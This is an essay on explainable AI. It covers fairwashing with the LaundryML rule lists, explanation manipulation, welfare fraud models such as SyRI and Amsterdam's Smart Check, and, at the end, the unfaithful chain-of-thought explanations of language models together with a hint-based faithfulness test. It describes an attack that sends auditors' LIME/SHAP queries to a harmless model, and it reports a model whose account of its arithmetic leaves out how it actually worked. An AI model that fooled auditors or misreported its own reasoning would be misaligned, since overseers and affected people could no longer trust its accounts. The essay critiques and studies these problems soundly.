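When a bank refuses Ana a loan, it usually also chooses the explanation she gets. It can choose one that hides a fault in its model, and if that explanation satisfies her, she will not look for the fault. She might then have been better off with no explanation, because she would at least have known that the reason was missing.

Companies have a motive to conceal unfairness, because making a model fairer can reduce its performance, while satisfying regulators and the public only requires looking fair. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that the pressure on companies to be fair comes from these two groups.

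### Fair-looking descriptions of an unfair model

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company could do this systematically. The paper defines fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values when it may not. In its main scenario, a group of people complain about an opaque model, and the company responds with a short list of rules that supposedly describes it. The company wants a list that matches the model closely enough to be believable but treats, for example, men and women more equally than the model does.

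They measure the match by fidelity, the share of people for whom the list and the model give the same result. They measure unfairness by the gap between two groups, such as the difference between the percentages of men and women whom a bank approves. Their program, LaundryML, adapts CORELS, which Rudin and her colleagues used to build readable rule lists for Florida defendants. LaundryML adds a penalty for unfairness, so it looks for lists with a low value of

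(1 − β) × share of mismatches + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

A higher β gives more weight to looking fair and less to matching the model. The program produced 50 lists for each setting, and a dishonest company could pick whichever suited it best. Aïvodji and colleagues picked the list that most closely matched the model among those that at least halved the gap.

| | US census data: does this person earn over $50,000? | Florida data: will this person reoffend? |
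|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Men and women | Black and white defendants |
| Gap in the opaque model | 13 points | 17 points |
| Gap in the rule list | 5.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Fidelity of the rule list | 90.8% | 74.8% |

They also ran an auditing tool that ranks features by their influence on the output. It ranked sex second for the census model but last for its rule list. The census result is more worrying than the Florida one, because the Florida list disagreed with its model about one defendant in four, and anyone who compared a few dozen cases would notice.

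A fair rule list can closely match an unfair model because the two need to differ on only a few decisions. Suppose a bank approves 300 of 500 men and 240 of 500 women, a gap of 12 points. A rule list agrees with the bank about everyone except 30 of the refused women, whom it would approve, and 30 of the approved men, whom it would refuse. The list approves 270 men and 270 women, so it has no gap, and its fidelity is 94 percent. With two groups of equal size, a list with fidelity *F* can hide a gap of up to 2(1 − *F*). When one group is smaller, fewer decisions need to differ. If only 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, changing 20 of their results closes a gap of 20 points and leaves fidelity at 98 percent.

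Each of those 30 women could notice that the list approves her although the bank refused her. LaundryML can avoid this by making a separate list for each person who complains. That list has to agree with the model about her and look fair among people similar to her. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable prediction from the census model. At the highest β, for each of them the program found a list with no unfairness.

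This is easier than it sounds, because a list that gives everyone around her the same bad result agrees with the model about her and has no gap between men and women. But a company that answers complaints one at a time could still get away with such explanations. An advocate who collected many of them would have a better chance of noticing that they are inconsistent.

### How well outsiders can detect fairwashing

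In their early tests, Aïvodji and colleagues found that a rule list matched the model slightly less well for people outside the group it was made for, which might have exposed the company. Their follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), makes this look unlikely, because manipulated explanations worked about as well for new people, and even for models they had not been built to imitate. Across four datasets, simple formulas showed at most half the unfairness of the opaque models they imitated, while keeping fidelity above 92 percent for census incomes, 96 percent for a bank's marketing calls, 81 percent for Florida defendants and 90 percent for credit card defaults. The credit card result is unimpressive because those models had a gap of only 2 or 3 points to hide.

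The misleading explanations also matched the model about as closely as honest ones did, so an auditor can't tell them apart by fidelity alone. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating how much unfairness varies among all the explanations that match the model well. If unfairness ranges from 1 to 20 points, the fairness of the company's chosen explanation is not evidence that the model is fair.

Another test compares fidelity between groups, since a large difference can indicate fairwashing. The bank's list passes this test because it was wrong about 30 women and 30 men, which makes its fidelity 94 percent for both groups. If it had been wrong about 60 women and no men, its fidelity would have been 88 percent for women and 100 percent for men. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) discusses this test and reports that, in general, nobody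 can eliminate fairwashing.

A company can also change how its model behaves under examination. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2020 attack in which a program detects the unrealistic cases that LIME and SHAP generate and sends them to a harmless model, while a discriminatory model evaluates real applicants. LIME and SHAP then produce explanations that look fair. The same survey cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and doesn't inspect the model.

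However, an auditor who can see the predictions doesn't need explanations to find a gap like the bank's. She can count how many men and women it approves. Fairwashing therefore mainly endangers people like Ana, who see only an explanation, and auditors who see only what the company shows them.

The second problem is that, under European rules, auditors typically query a platform through an interface the platform controls, as Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. The platform could connect that interface to a fair model and use a different one for its customers. An auditor with no other source cannot detect this. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose comparing the interface with an independent source of information about the platform's behaviour, which can be useful even if it doesn't match the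 interface perfectly. CK, the woman in the Austrian credit dispute, had grounds for this kind of suspicion because the agency had shown her one assessment and sent the phone company another.

### Choosing among true explanations

A fairwashed rule list is wrong about some people, but a company can also mislead someone with a true explanation, because a single decision usually has many true counterfactual explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that prefers to lend to one demographic group for no good reason. The bank could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to that group. Instead it hides the discrimination by telling her, also truthfully, that she would have got the loan with twice her income.

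The philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh warn about this general kind of "explanation hacking". They mainly criticize recourse advice, and they think explanations should aim at understanding instead. A bank that gives only advice people can follow will never mention Ana's sex or age, whether or not it discriminates.

Advertising revenue can make it more tempting to choose one true explanation over another. In *Monetizing Explainable AI*, Travis Greene and colleagues describe a platform that would combine explanations of automated decisions with targeted advertising. Suppose the platform can truthfully tell Ana that she needs either to earn 3,000 more or to owe 2,000 less. A company selling training courses pays €50 for each customer the platform sends it, and a debt adviser pays €12. If 10 percent of applicants would sign up for the course and 30 percent would see the adviser,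 the platform makes an average of €5 per applicant from the first explanation and €3.60 from the second. It therefore tells Ana to earn more, although three times as many applicants would act on the advice to reduce their debt.

Advertising might also pay for explanations that companies would not otherwise provide, so Ana could still be better off than with no explanation. But the platform would earn its money from refusals, and it would have no reason to tell her that the bank had made a mistake, because a successful complaint would not sell any courses.

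### Loan officers who avoided the explanation

An explanation can also fail because decision-makers would rather not see it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers for a private American lender, deciding on real loans of $10,000. An AI had rated one of two unemployed borrowers as low risk and the other as high risk. According to the experiment's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), participants could follow the AI and approve one loan or override it and approve both. Some received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar only if the borrower repaid.

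*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that roughly 80 percent of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation of it. The repayment bonus made people more eager to see the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, a relative increase of 19.5 percent, according to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*. This difference shrank when Chan described the explanations as purely financial, and almost disappeared when he replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details, such as whether a phone number was odd or even. People with money at stake were therefore avoiding information about discrimination in particular.

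When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6 percent, more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally. These figures imply a rise from about 18 to about 26 percent, so most people who learned of the bias still followed the AI.

Chan also let participants reduce the bonuses of others who had accepted a biased recommendation in their own financial interest. On average, participants took away 13.3 percent of earnings. The penalties were 51 percent higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered, which suggests that participants did not accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse.

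Some people avoid explanations for more innocent reasons. In a second experiment, an AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether that was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the time earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because it could now reveal that the AI had misjudged the borrower. Yet their offers fell by 25.6 percent, and rose by 23.7 percent only when a short tutorial explained this reasoning.

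A bank could therefore install an explanation tool that its staff rarely open and still describe its lending as explainable. Applicants would be treated no better than under an opaque system, but regulators might worry less about them. A real loan officer has more at stake than a dollar, including the risk of a discrimination claim. She might check the explanation to protect herself, or avoid it so that she can later say she did not know.

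### Explanations that reduce appeals

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked in general, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, gives the results on seven-point scales. Explanations raised participants' confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with the general one and 4.33 with the specific one.

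The release presents this as good news for courts, and it may be. If a ruling is sound and the losing side understands why, giving up an appeal saves them money and disappointment. The researchers found that explanations built trust by making the process seem fair, above all by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. In two earlier experiments, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that a hearing and a more interpretable ruling narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges (*Having Your Day in Robot Court*). People who lose in court have good reason to care how it treats them, and a court that explains itself may deserve more trust than one that doesn't.

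But the reported results don't indicate that participants became better at telling right rulings from wrong ones. The general explanation contained no information about their own case, yet it reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, while the specific one reduced it by 0.93. A defender could answer that learning how a system works gives people some evidence of whether it is reliable. But a general description of a bad system might reassure them just as much.

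Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them wrong, and explanations reduce the share of people who appeal from 60 to 45 percent, whatever the merits of their case. Of the 150 appeals no longer made, 135 would have been wasted effort because the ruling was right. In the other 15 cases, someone accepts a wrong ruling that an appeal might have corrected. The court would see less work and more trust, and could easily count the change as a success. An explanation that helped people judge their own cases would reduce appeals against the 900 correct rulings and increase appeals against the 100 wrong ones.

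To choose between the two readings, researchers would have to give explanations to people with sound rulings and people with unsound ones, and compare how many in each group appeal. Studying real litigants would be better still, but the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in British justice, found no study of the effects on people whose cases had gone through an AI-assisted process. People imagining a defeat have nothing at stake, while someone facing eviction might appeal however respectful the explanation was. Even in the experiment, participants given an explanation leaned slightly towards appealing on average.

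Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, fears that European law encourages explanations that conceal unfairness or discourage challenge. He reads the ruling in CK's case as letting companies write the explanations and choose what they include, and objects that people now have a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. He accepts that people can value a fair procedure regardless of its effect on the outcome, but warns that this makes them easier to manipulate.

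Many people expect explanations to encourage challenges. In interviews for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), people described explanations as a way to find errors, expose discrimination in hiring and prepare a challenge. One American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." This is compatible with the Irish experiment, because an explanation can give someone better grounds for an appeal and also make her less inclined to bring one.

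### Protection against misleading explanations

Defenders of explanation can fairly argue that most of these problems call for better rules rather than withholding explanations. Explanations have exposed serious faults in several cases already described, including the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk and the text classifier that relied on the word "Posting". In both cases, researchers who wanted to find faults had access to the model and chose the explanation method themselves, whereas in fairwashing someone who wants to hide faults chooses the method.

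Requiring faithful explanations would rule out the bank's false rule list, if anyone could check whether the list was faithful. Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen doubt that post-hoc methods can meet such a requirement. They call algorithmic explainability a "bait and switch" because it is presented as giving the reasons behind an opaque model's decision but gives an account constructed afterwards. Like Rudin, they prefer interpretable models where the stakes are high, and Metikoš hopes that courts will read such a requirement into the EU's AI Act.

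The rule lists that LaundryML produces show why this would help. They are the kind Rudin recommends, and they deceive people only because another model makes the decisions. A regulator could therefore hold a company to its own explanation. If the bank said that its model follows a rule list, it would have to approve the 30 women whom the list approves. If the bank objected that the list is less accurate than its model, it would have to admit that the list was not a full description and say where the two differ.

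Requiring explanations to be faithful does not stop the bank from choosing which one to give, because the advice to earn twice as much was already faithful. Someone other than the bank has to choose. Regulators could fix the rule for selecting counterfactuals, or applicants could put their own questions to the model, as Huang and Grote propose. Even these measures will miss discrimination by proxy. If a model penalizes neighbourhoods where most residents belong to one ethnic group, changing an applicant's ethnicity in the data does not change the result. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare outcomes between ethnic groups, using real decisions that the bank did not select.

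Metikoš also wants critical outsiders to have as much access to these systems as possible. Regulators and judges can examine a company's secrets on a person's behalf, but he thinks they are already overloaded and that companies will use the procedure to delay. Outside experts would share the work, and unlike the bank, they gain nothing if Ana gives up.

### When a true explanation deceives

Suppose the bank truthfully tells Ana that it would have approved her if she had earned 3,000 more. Because she asked why it refused her, she will take this as the reason and assume that the bank isn't leaving out a worse one. If the bank knows that it would also have approved her had she been a man, and mentions only her income to keep her from finding out, it deceives her as surely as if it had lied. In both cases she loses the chance to complain.

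The same sentence can be honest. Ana can't act on the fact that men get better scores, so there is good reason to leave it out of a list of things she could change. The bank can avoid misleading her by presenting the sentence as advice and telling her separately whether her sex affected the result. A court can also explain to a losing party how its AI works, as long as it doesn't present the explanation as evidence that the ruling is right without having checked.

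A bank that does not know about the discrimination misleads Ana without deceiving her. But if it avoided finding out, like the loan officers who did not open the explanation, it is almost as much to blame as if it had known. Chan's participants punished the choice not to find out more heavily.

A useful test is whether the bank could tell Ana how it chose her explanation. If it told her about her income because that was the smallest change that would have been enough, disclosing this reason would leave the advice just as useful. But if it chose income because the other explanation mentioned her sex, disclosing that would lead her to consult a lawyer.

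## Welfare fraud models and what the public is owed

Governments use risk models to help decide which welfare applicants and recipients to investigate for fraud. An investigation can hurt someone who has done nothing wrong. In Amsterdam, officials can demand an applicant's bank records, summon her to city hall and sometimes visit her home unannounced, while she waits for money she needs. She has much the same reasons as Leah or CK for wanting to understand and contest her treatment. Officials also act on behalf of the public, who may want to know how they choose whom to investigate.

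The Dutch national government refused to reveal how its SyRI system worked, and in February 2020 a court struck down the law that authorized the system. Amsterdam, by contrast, let outsiders examine its own model, Smart Check, and abandoned it after a pilot in 2023.

### A secret risk model in court

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (system risk indication), combined records from different public bodies to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020), the government introduced it despite major objections from the Dutch Data Protection Authority and the Council of State.

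The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) sets out what the judges could establish about the system. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing records. Each risk indicator earned a person points, with more points for rarer indicators. A total above a cut-off made the person a potential hit. When lawmakers debated SyRI, they mentioned possible indicators such as having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles within a short time. If the garages were worth 6 points, the vehicles 5 and the cut-off were 10, someone with both would score 11 and be a potential hit.

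An analyst then checked the hits, and the government issued a "risk report" on anyone who seemed worth investigating. It could keep the report for two years. The law did not require anyone to tell the person about it, although she could ask to see what the register held on her.

Several civil society groups, supported by a trade union federation, argued that this violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court agreed with the government that welfare fraud, which the government put at between half a billion and one billion euros, was a pressing problem, and held that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. But it ruled that the law did not strike a fair balance, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

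The secrecy mattered to the court for several reasons. People could hardly defend themselves against a risk report without knowing what had led to it. Those whom SyRI had not flagged could not tell whether the government had handled their data properly. The government had also used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, so the system risked linking fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, and outsiders could not check whether the safeguards prevented this. The judges said that even they could not tell whether SyRI was, as the State assured them, a simple decision tree and not a self-learning system.

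The SyRI ruling does not ban secret models. The court found that nobody could rule out discrimination by the system, but it did not find that any had occurred. It also objected that no independent body had checked beforehand whether each project needed so much data. The court left open whether other legal safeguards could make up for the public's inability to see the model, so a secret system under strong independent supervision might survive a legal challenge.

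The court also ruled the two individual plaintiffs' claims inadmissible. The organizations won without having to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged any particular person.

### An explainable model that failed its pilot

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal over childcare benefits came to light. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for benefit fraud, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

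Amsterdam wanted a model that would send fewer welfare applications for investigation but find more errors among them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. Trouw, a Dutch newspaper, investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Their fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

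Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. A model of this type learns a separate curve for each input, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk score. It then adds up the results. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file for her and whether she had received benefits before. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

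If an application scored above 0.56, an employee checked whether it needed investigating. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, a second employee then investigated and a third made the final decision.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how the journalists tested the model. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. An application counted as "wrongly flagged" if the model selected it but the city's investigators judged that it did not need investigation.

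| Process | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, in tests | Men (by 14%), people without Dutch citizenship (by 30%) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) |
| Corrected model, in tests | Almost no difference by nationality |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

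To correct the first model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened whatever link the model had learned between errors and the circumstances typical of non-Western applicants.

The city first had to decide what counted as bias. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much depends on this choice:

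| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But suppose it had reduced the 17.7 percent to 13.7 without losing any correct flags. About 28 percent of flags against non-Dutch applicants would then have been wrong, compared with almost 40 percent for Dutch applicants, and the gap on the last measure would have nearly doubled. If one group's applications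 need investigating more often than another's, no realistic model can equalize all of these measures. Someone still has to choose between them, even if the model can be explained.

In the pilot, Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. One likely reason is that the city had marked more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. If half of 1,000 applications were faulty, a model that catches 70 percent of faulty applications and wrongly flags 20 percent of sound ones would make 350 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. If only 7 percent were faulty, the same model would make 49 correct flags and 186 wrong ones. Nobody could discover this problem just by reading the model.

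Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed the excess of flags, but it can't explain as readily why the bias changed direction. Chance may account for part of that change, since there were so few applications. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the algorithm researcher Hilde Weerts argues more broadly that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened.

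The pilot did not show that the model was less fair than the caseworkers. The model had completely replaced their first screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. When the city ended the project in November 2023, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### What openness achieved in Amsterdam

People outside the project could see Smart Check's faults and argue about them, which the judges in the SyRI case could not do. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and leave out age. The journalists confirmed the bias in the first model and found that applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, a disparity the city had never checked for. The city official who stopped the pilot said he would have found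 it very hard to justify a model with so much bias.

However, the city and the journalists found these faults mostly because they had access to the model's results. They counted mistakes for each group, which they could also have done with a neural network. The explainable design instead helped people judge whether it was reasonable to treat someone as suspicious because of, say, how many addresses she had on file.

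Published information can also be wrong. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. But after an update in September 2025, the entry still contained the claims that the model is better than employees at finding applications to investigate and that it treats most groups more equally. Anyone who read only the entry would not learn that the pilot contradicted the first claim and cast doubt on the second.

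The most basic objections to Smart Check did not concern how the model worked, and would have applied even if it had passed every test. In March 2022 the Participation Council called for an end to the experiment because it affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, doubted that a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do.

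### Why power must be open to view

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that a government must do more than use its power for good ends. Because power over others limits their freedom and places some people above the rest, it must also be used through proper procedures and by people who have a right to use it. Lazar calls these conditions legitimacy and authority. In a democracy, officials get this right from citizens, who authorize them to act. Both conditions depend on what Lazar calls publicity, meaning that any reasonably competent citizen must be able to tell whether officials are meeting them.

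Lazar argues that officials must meet the conditions and that people must be able to tell that they do. In Lazar's example, a town uses a secret computer system to appoint 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of whom it chose. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. He may be a constable, but he has no way to show it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority over you. The argument about legitimacy is similar. Citizens cannot hold officials to limits if they cannot know whether officials exceed them, and people who cannot tell whether they are being treated as equals do not, in Lazar's view, have equal standing.

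Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on the interests of the person affected. Lazar argues that officials owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole. They do not have to explain every decision, as long as they could if asked, and they can often explain the system instead. Citizens need to know what rules the system applies, what data it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether small changes in the data would reverse its results, and who authorized it.

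SyRI fails this test. Smart Check does well on rules and data but worse on authority. A government can publish everything about a model and still lack proper authority to use it. Staff had worked on Smart Check for years before members of Amsterdam's elected city council learned of it in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, thought the city should have let the council decide instead of just informing it.

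Lazar also answers the argument that accuracy matters more than explanation. That argument is persuasive in medicine because researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. These conditions are often missing when governments exercise power. Amsterdam admitted that whether a past case had been "worth investigating" was partly a matter of opinion, so it had no firm standard for judging accuracy. The city thought it shared applicants' interest in avoiding debt, but the Participation Council distrusted the project from the start.

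Another of Lazar's arguments is weaker. Lazar thinks a community that relies on models nobody understands is in a similar position to someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. She governs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. But the comparison fits an untested model much better than a tested one, because a city has reason to expect success from a well-tested opaque model, while the horoscope reader has no reason to expect it.

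### Reasons for permitting a system

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure reaches a similar conclusion from John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that people who exercise political power must justify it with reasons that citizens can accept despite their different moral and religious views. Maclure wants the law to require organizations to show that they can explain and justify any algorithmic decision that affects people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. Michael Da Silva sets out Maclure's argument in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* in order to reject it.

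Maclure answers the objection that human minds are opaque too by arguing that courts, hearings and administrative reviews examine the reasons judges and officials give. No comparable institutions turn a complex model's workings into reasons people can discuss.

Da Silva replies that the demand for public reasons can be read in two ways. The first requires someone to know how a system reaches its outputs, which is a stricter standard than anyone applies to drugs. The second requires the government to have good public reasons for permitting the system, and an opaque system can meet that standard. A regulator can publish the evidence that a diagnostic tool is safe and effective, and people can challenge that evidence. Da Silva also uses Maclure's point about institutions against Maclure. Clinical trials, safety reviews and professional guidelines already make up for gaps in what doctors understand,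 and with reforms such as regular outside audits they could do the same for AI.

This reply is convincing for medical tools with modest risks, the main ones it is meant to defend, but not for SyRI. The State told the court that the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate had validated the risk models, but it showed the judges no evidence of this. The same inspectorate analysed the data, could take part in projects, and sat on the body that advised on them. Welfare models rarely undergo anything like the independent review that a new drug does.

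Suppose an independent agency tests an opaque welfare model and finds that it reduces needless investigations for every group, and parliament approves it. The model then flags Noor, who has applied for benefits. The city can tell her why it uses the model, but not why it suspects her. If the city only wants to see her bank statements, explaining why it uses the model may be enough. Travellers accept random searches at airports, although nobody has a particular reason to suspect them, because the burden is small and everyone shares the risk. An unannounced visit to Noor's home is a much greater burden, and the city needs a reason specific to her to justify it.

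### Justification instead of explanation

Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen call algorithmic explainability a "bait and switch". With Savulescu, they have since argued in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) that people subject to automated decisions need a right to a justification rather than an explanation.

Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are meant to provide motivating reasons, which move someone to act, but can't because they only approximate the model. People can still give normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, when the model is opaque. If an algorithm places a patient, Tom, low in the queue for a kidney, the people in charge can defend his place by comparing his need, chance of a successful transplant and expected years of life with those of other patients. They can also check that his race played no part. Babic and colleagues want people to do this moral reasoning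 and doubt that anyone should automate it.

They add that understanding a system does not make it acceptable. A kidney queue could be completely transparent, and fair except that it reduces the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Tom would understand the rule and still have good reason to object to it.

Officials can sometimes justify a decision to someone without knowing what caused it. If Noor has savings above the legal limit, that justifies refusing her benefits, whatever first made the city look at her file. The decision to investigate her is different, because its cause may be what she objects to. If the city picked her because of her foreign surname, it wronged her, even if it could have found a good reason to investigate her afterwards.

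An example from Babic and colleagues supports the same conclusion. During a flu outbreak, a hospital treats the sickest patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. The policy may still be justified if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital often fails to recognize how ill Black patients are. The refusal rates are the same in both cases, so the hospital has to know what produced them before it can justify them. The hospital could learn most of what it needs to know by comparing error rates between the groups, and would not need to trace the calculation for each patient.

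Lazar also objects that a justification can show that a decision was good, but not that officials reached it properly or had the authority to make it. A decision that nobody can justify may need explaining most of all. When Smart Check wrongly flagged people, the city had no justification to offer them, but it still had to find out what had gone wrong.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) makes a more modest proposal, using credit scoring as the example. Górski distinguishes how someone arrives at a conclusion from how they defend it, and thinks explainable AI methods mostly describe the first. When researchers showed lawyers the output of such methods, the lawyers were unsure what to make of it. Górski compares a bank that buys a credit score to a court that hears an expert witness. The court may follow the expert, but it cannot justify its judgment merely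 by saying that the expert decided.

A bank should therefore state the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and show how its decision follows from them. Babic and colleagues would replace explanation with justification. Górski reads the legal right to an explanation as covering both, but insists that formulas and weights are of little use to consumers.

In a welfare case, this might produce a letter telling Noor that her bank balance rose by €9,000 in a month in which she reported no income, and that the law requires the city to check applicants' assets. Noor could do far more with this letter than with a SHAP chart. For example, she could respond by showing that the money was her sister's. But an official could write the same letter whatever had led the city to investigate her. Suppose 200 applicants had a similar rise in their balance and the city investigated only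 40 of them. The rise is a good reason to investigate all 200, but it does not explain why Noor was among the 40. An auditor who compared the two groups could find out whether the city had mostly picked people with foreign surnames. Justifications need this kind of check as much as post-hoc explanations do, because officials can choose either kind of account to make a decision look good.

### Whether openness helps fraudsters

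The Dutch State said it kept SyRI's risk model secret because citizens could otherwise adjust their behaviour to it. This worry is reasonable. If people learn that the government looks for sudden rises in bank balances, those with undeclared income may keep it in cash.

Yet the law is also supposed to let people adjust their behaviour to its rules. The Hague District Court noted that a law interfering with private life must be clear enough for people to regulate their conduct by it, although it did not decide whether the SyRI law met this requirement. Someone who learns that two conflicting addresses make her look suspicious may correct her registration, which is what the government wants. Disclosure does harm when people can change an indicator while continuing the conduct it is meant to detect. Hiding cash is easier than erasing a record of past benefits, so the case for secrecy is stronger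 for some inputs than for others.

Secrecy also makes bad indicators harder to correct. Suppose one indicator helps the government find 50 fraudsters a year but also wrongly flags 300 honest people. If publishing it let 20 of the fraudsters escape, but critics then forced a correction that spared 200 of the honest people, many would think publication worthwhile, though with other numbers they might not.

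Lazar accepts that the risk of people gaming a system can outweigh the duty to explain it, but thinks this is mainly a reason not to explain it to the people being assessed. Since officials owe their explanations to the political community, they can give them to its representatives in confidence, as an army can explain its use of AI to elected overseers without informing the enemy. For SyRI, this could have meant showing the risk model to judges or an independent inspector. The public would then have to trust them to notice faults. In Amsterdam, the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved Smart Check, while the Participation Council opposed it, partly because it might discriminate.

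A government can also keep only the most sensitive details secret. It could publish the inputs, the purpose of each one and the error rates for different groups, while withholding the exact weights and the cut-off. It could also check some applications at random, which fraudsters cannot game. Random checks would show how common errors are among all applicants, which Amsterdam could not learn from its records of people officials had already decided to investigate.

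## Language models that state their own reasons

A language model is an AI system that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can give fluent reasons for an answer within seconds, and it can usually defend the opposite answer too if asked. The bank that refused Ana needed a separate program, such as LIME, to explain its model, whereas a language model writes its own explanations in ordinary words and answers follow-up questions. But it produces these explanations in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe how it reached its answer.

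*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers traced the calculations inside Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the process resembled using a memorized table for adding numbers near 36 to numbers near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying, the method taught in school. That method is correct, but the model's explanation left out the lookup.

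Many models also write out steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. Because these steps come before the answer, they can help produce it, so they are better candidates for the model's reasons than an explanation it writes afterwards.

### Planting a reason and looking for it

Researchers can rarely see everything that produced an answer. They can, however, add a cause of their own and check whether the stated reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this method. Suppose the test question asks what is causing a patient's anaemia:

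1. The model sees the plain question and picks B, the right answer.
2. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model now picks C, the hint counts as having influenced it. If it picks anything else, the researcher drops the case.
4. The researcher checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Reasoning that says it is deferring to the professor passes. Reasoning that argues for C from the blood results alone fails.

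The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers that pass. If the hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 70 of them, the rate is 70 percent.

The test can catch a model leaving out one known cause, but a pass does not show that the rest of the reasoning is true. The test can also slightly understate how faithful a model is, since adding any sentence to a question may change the answer. If 10 of the 100 answers would have moved to C anyway, a perfectly faithful model would score only 90.

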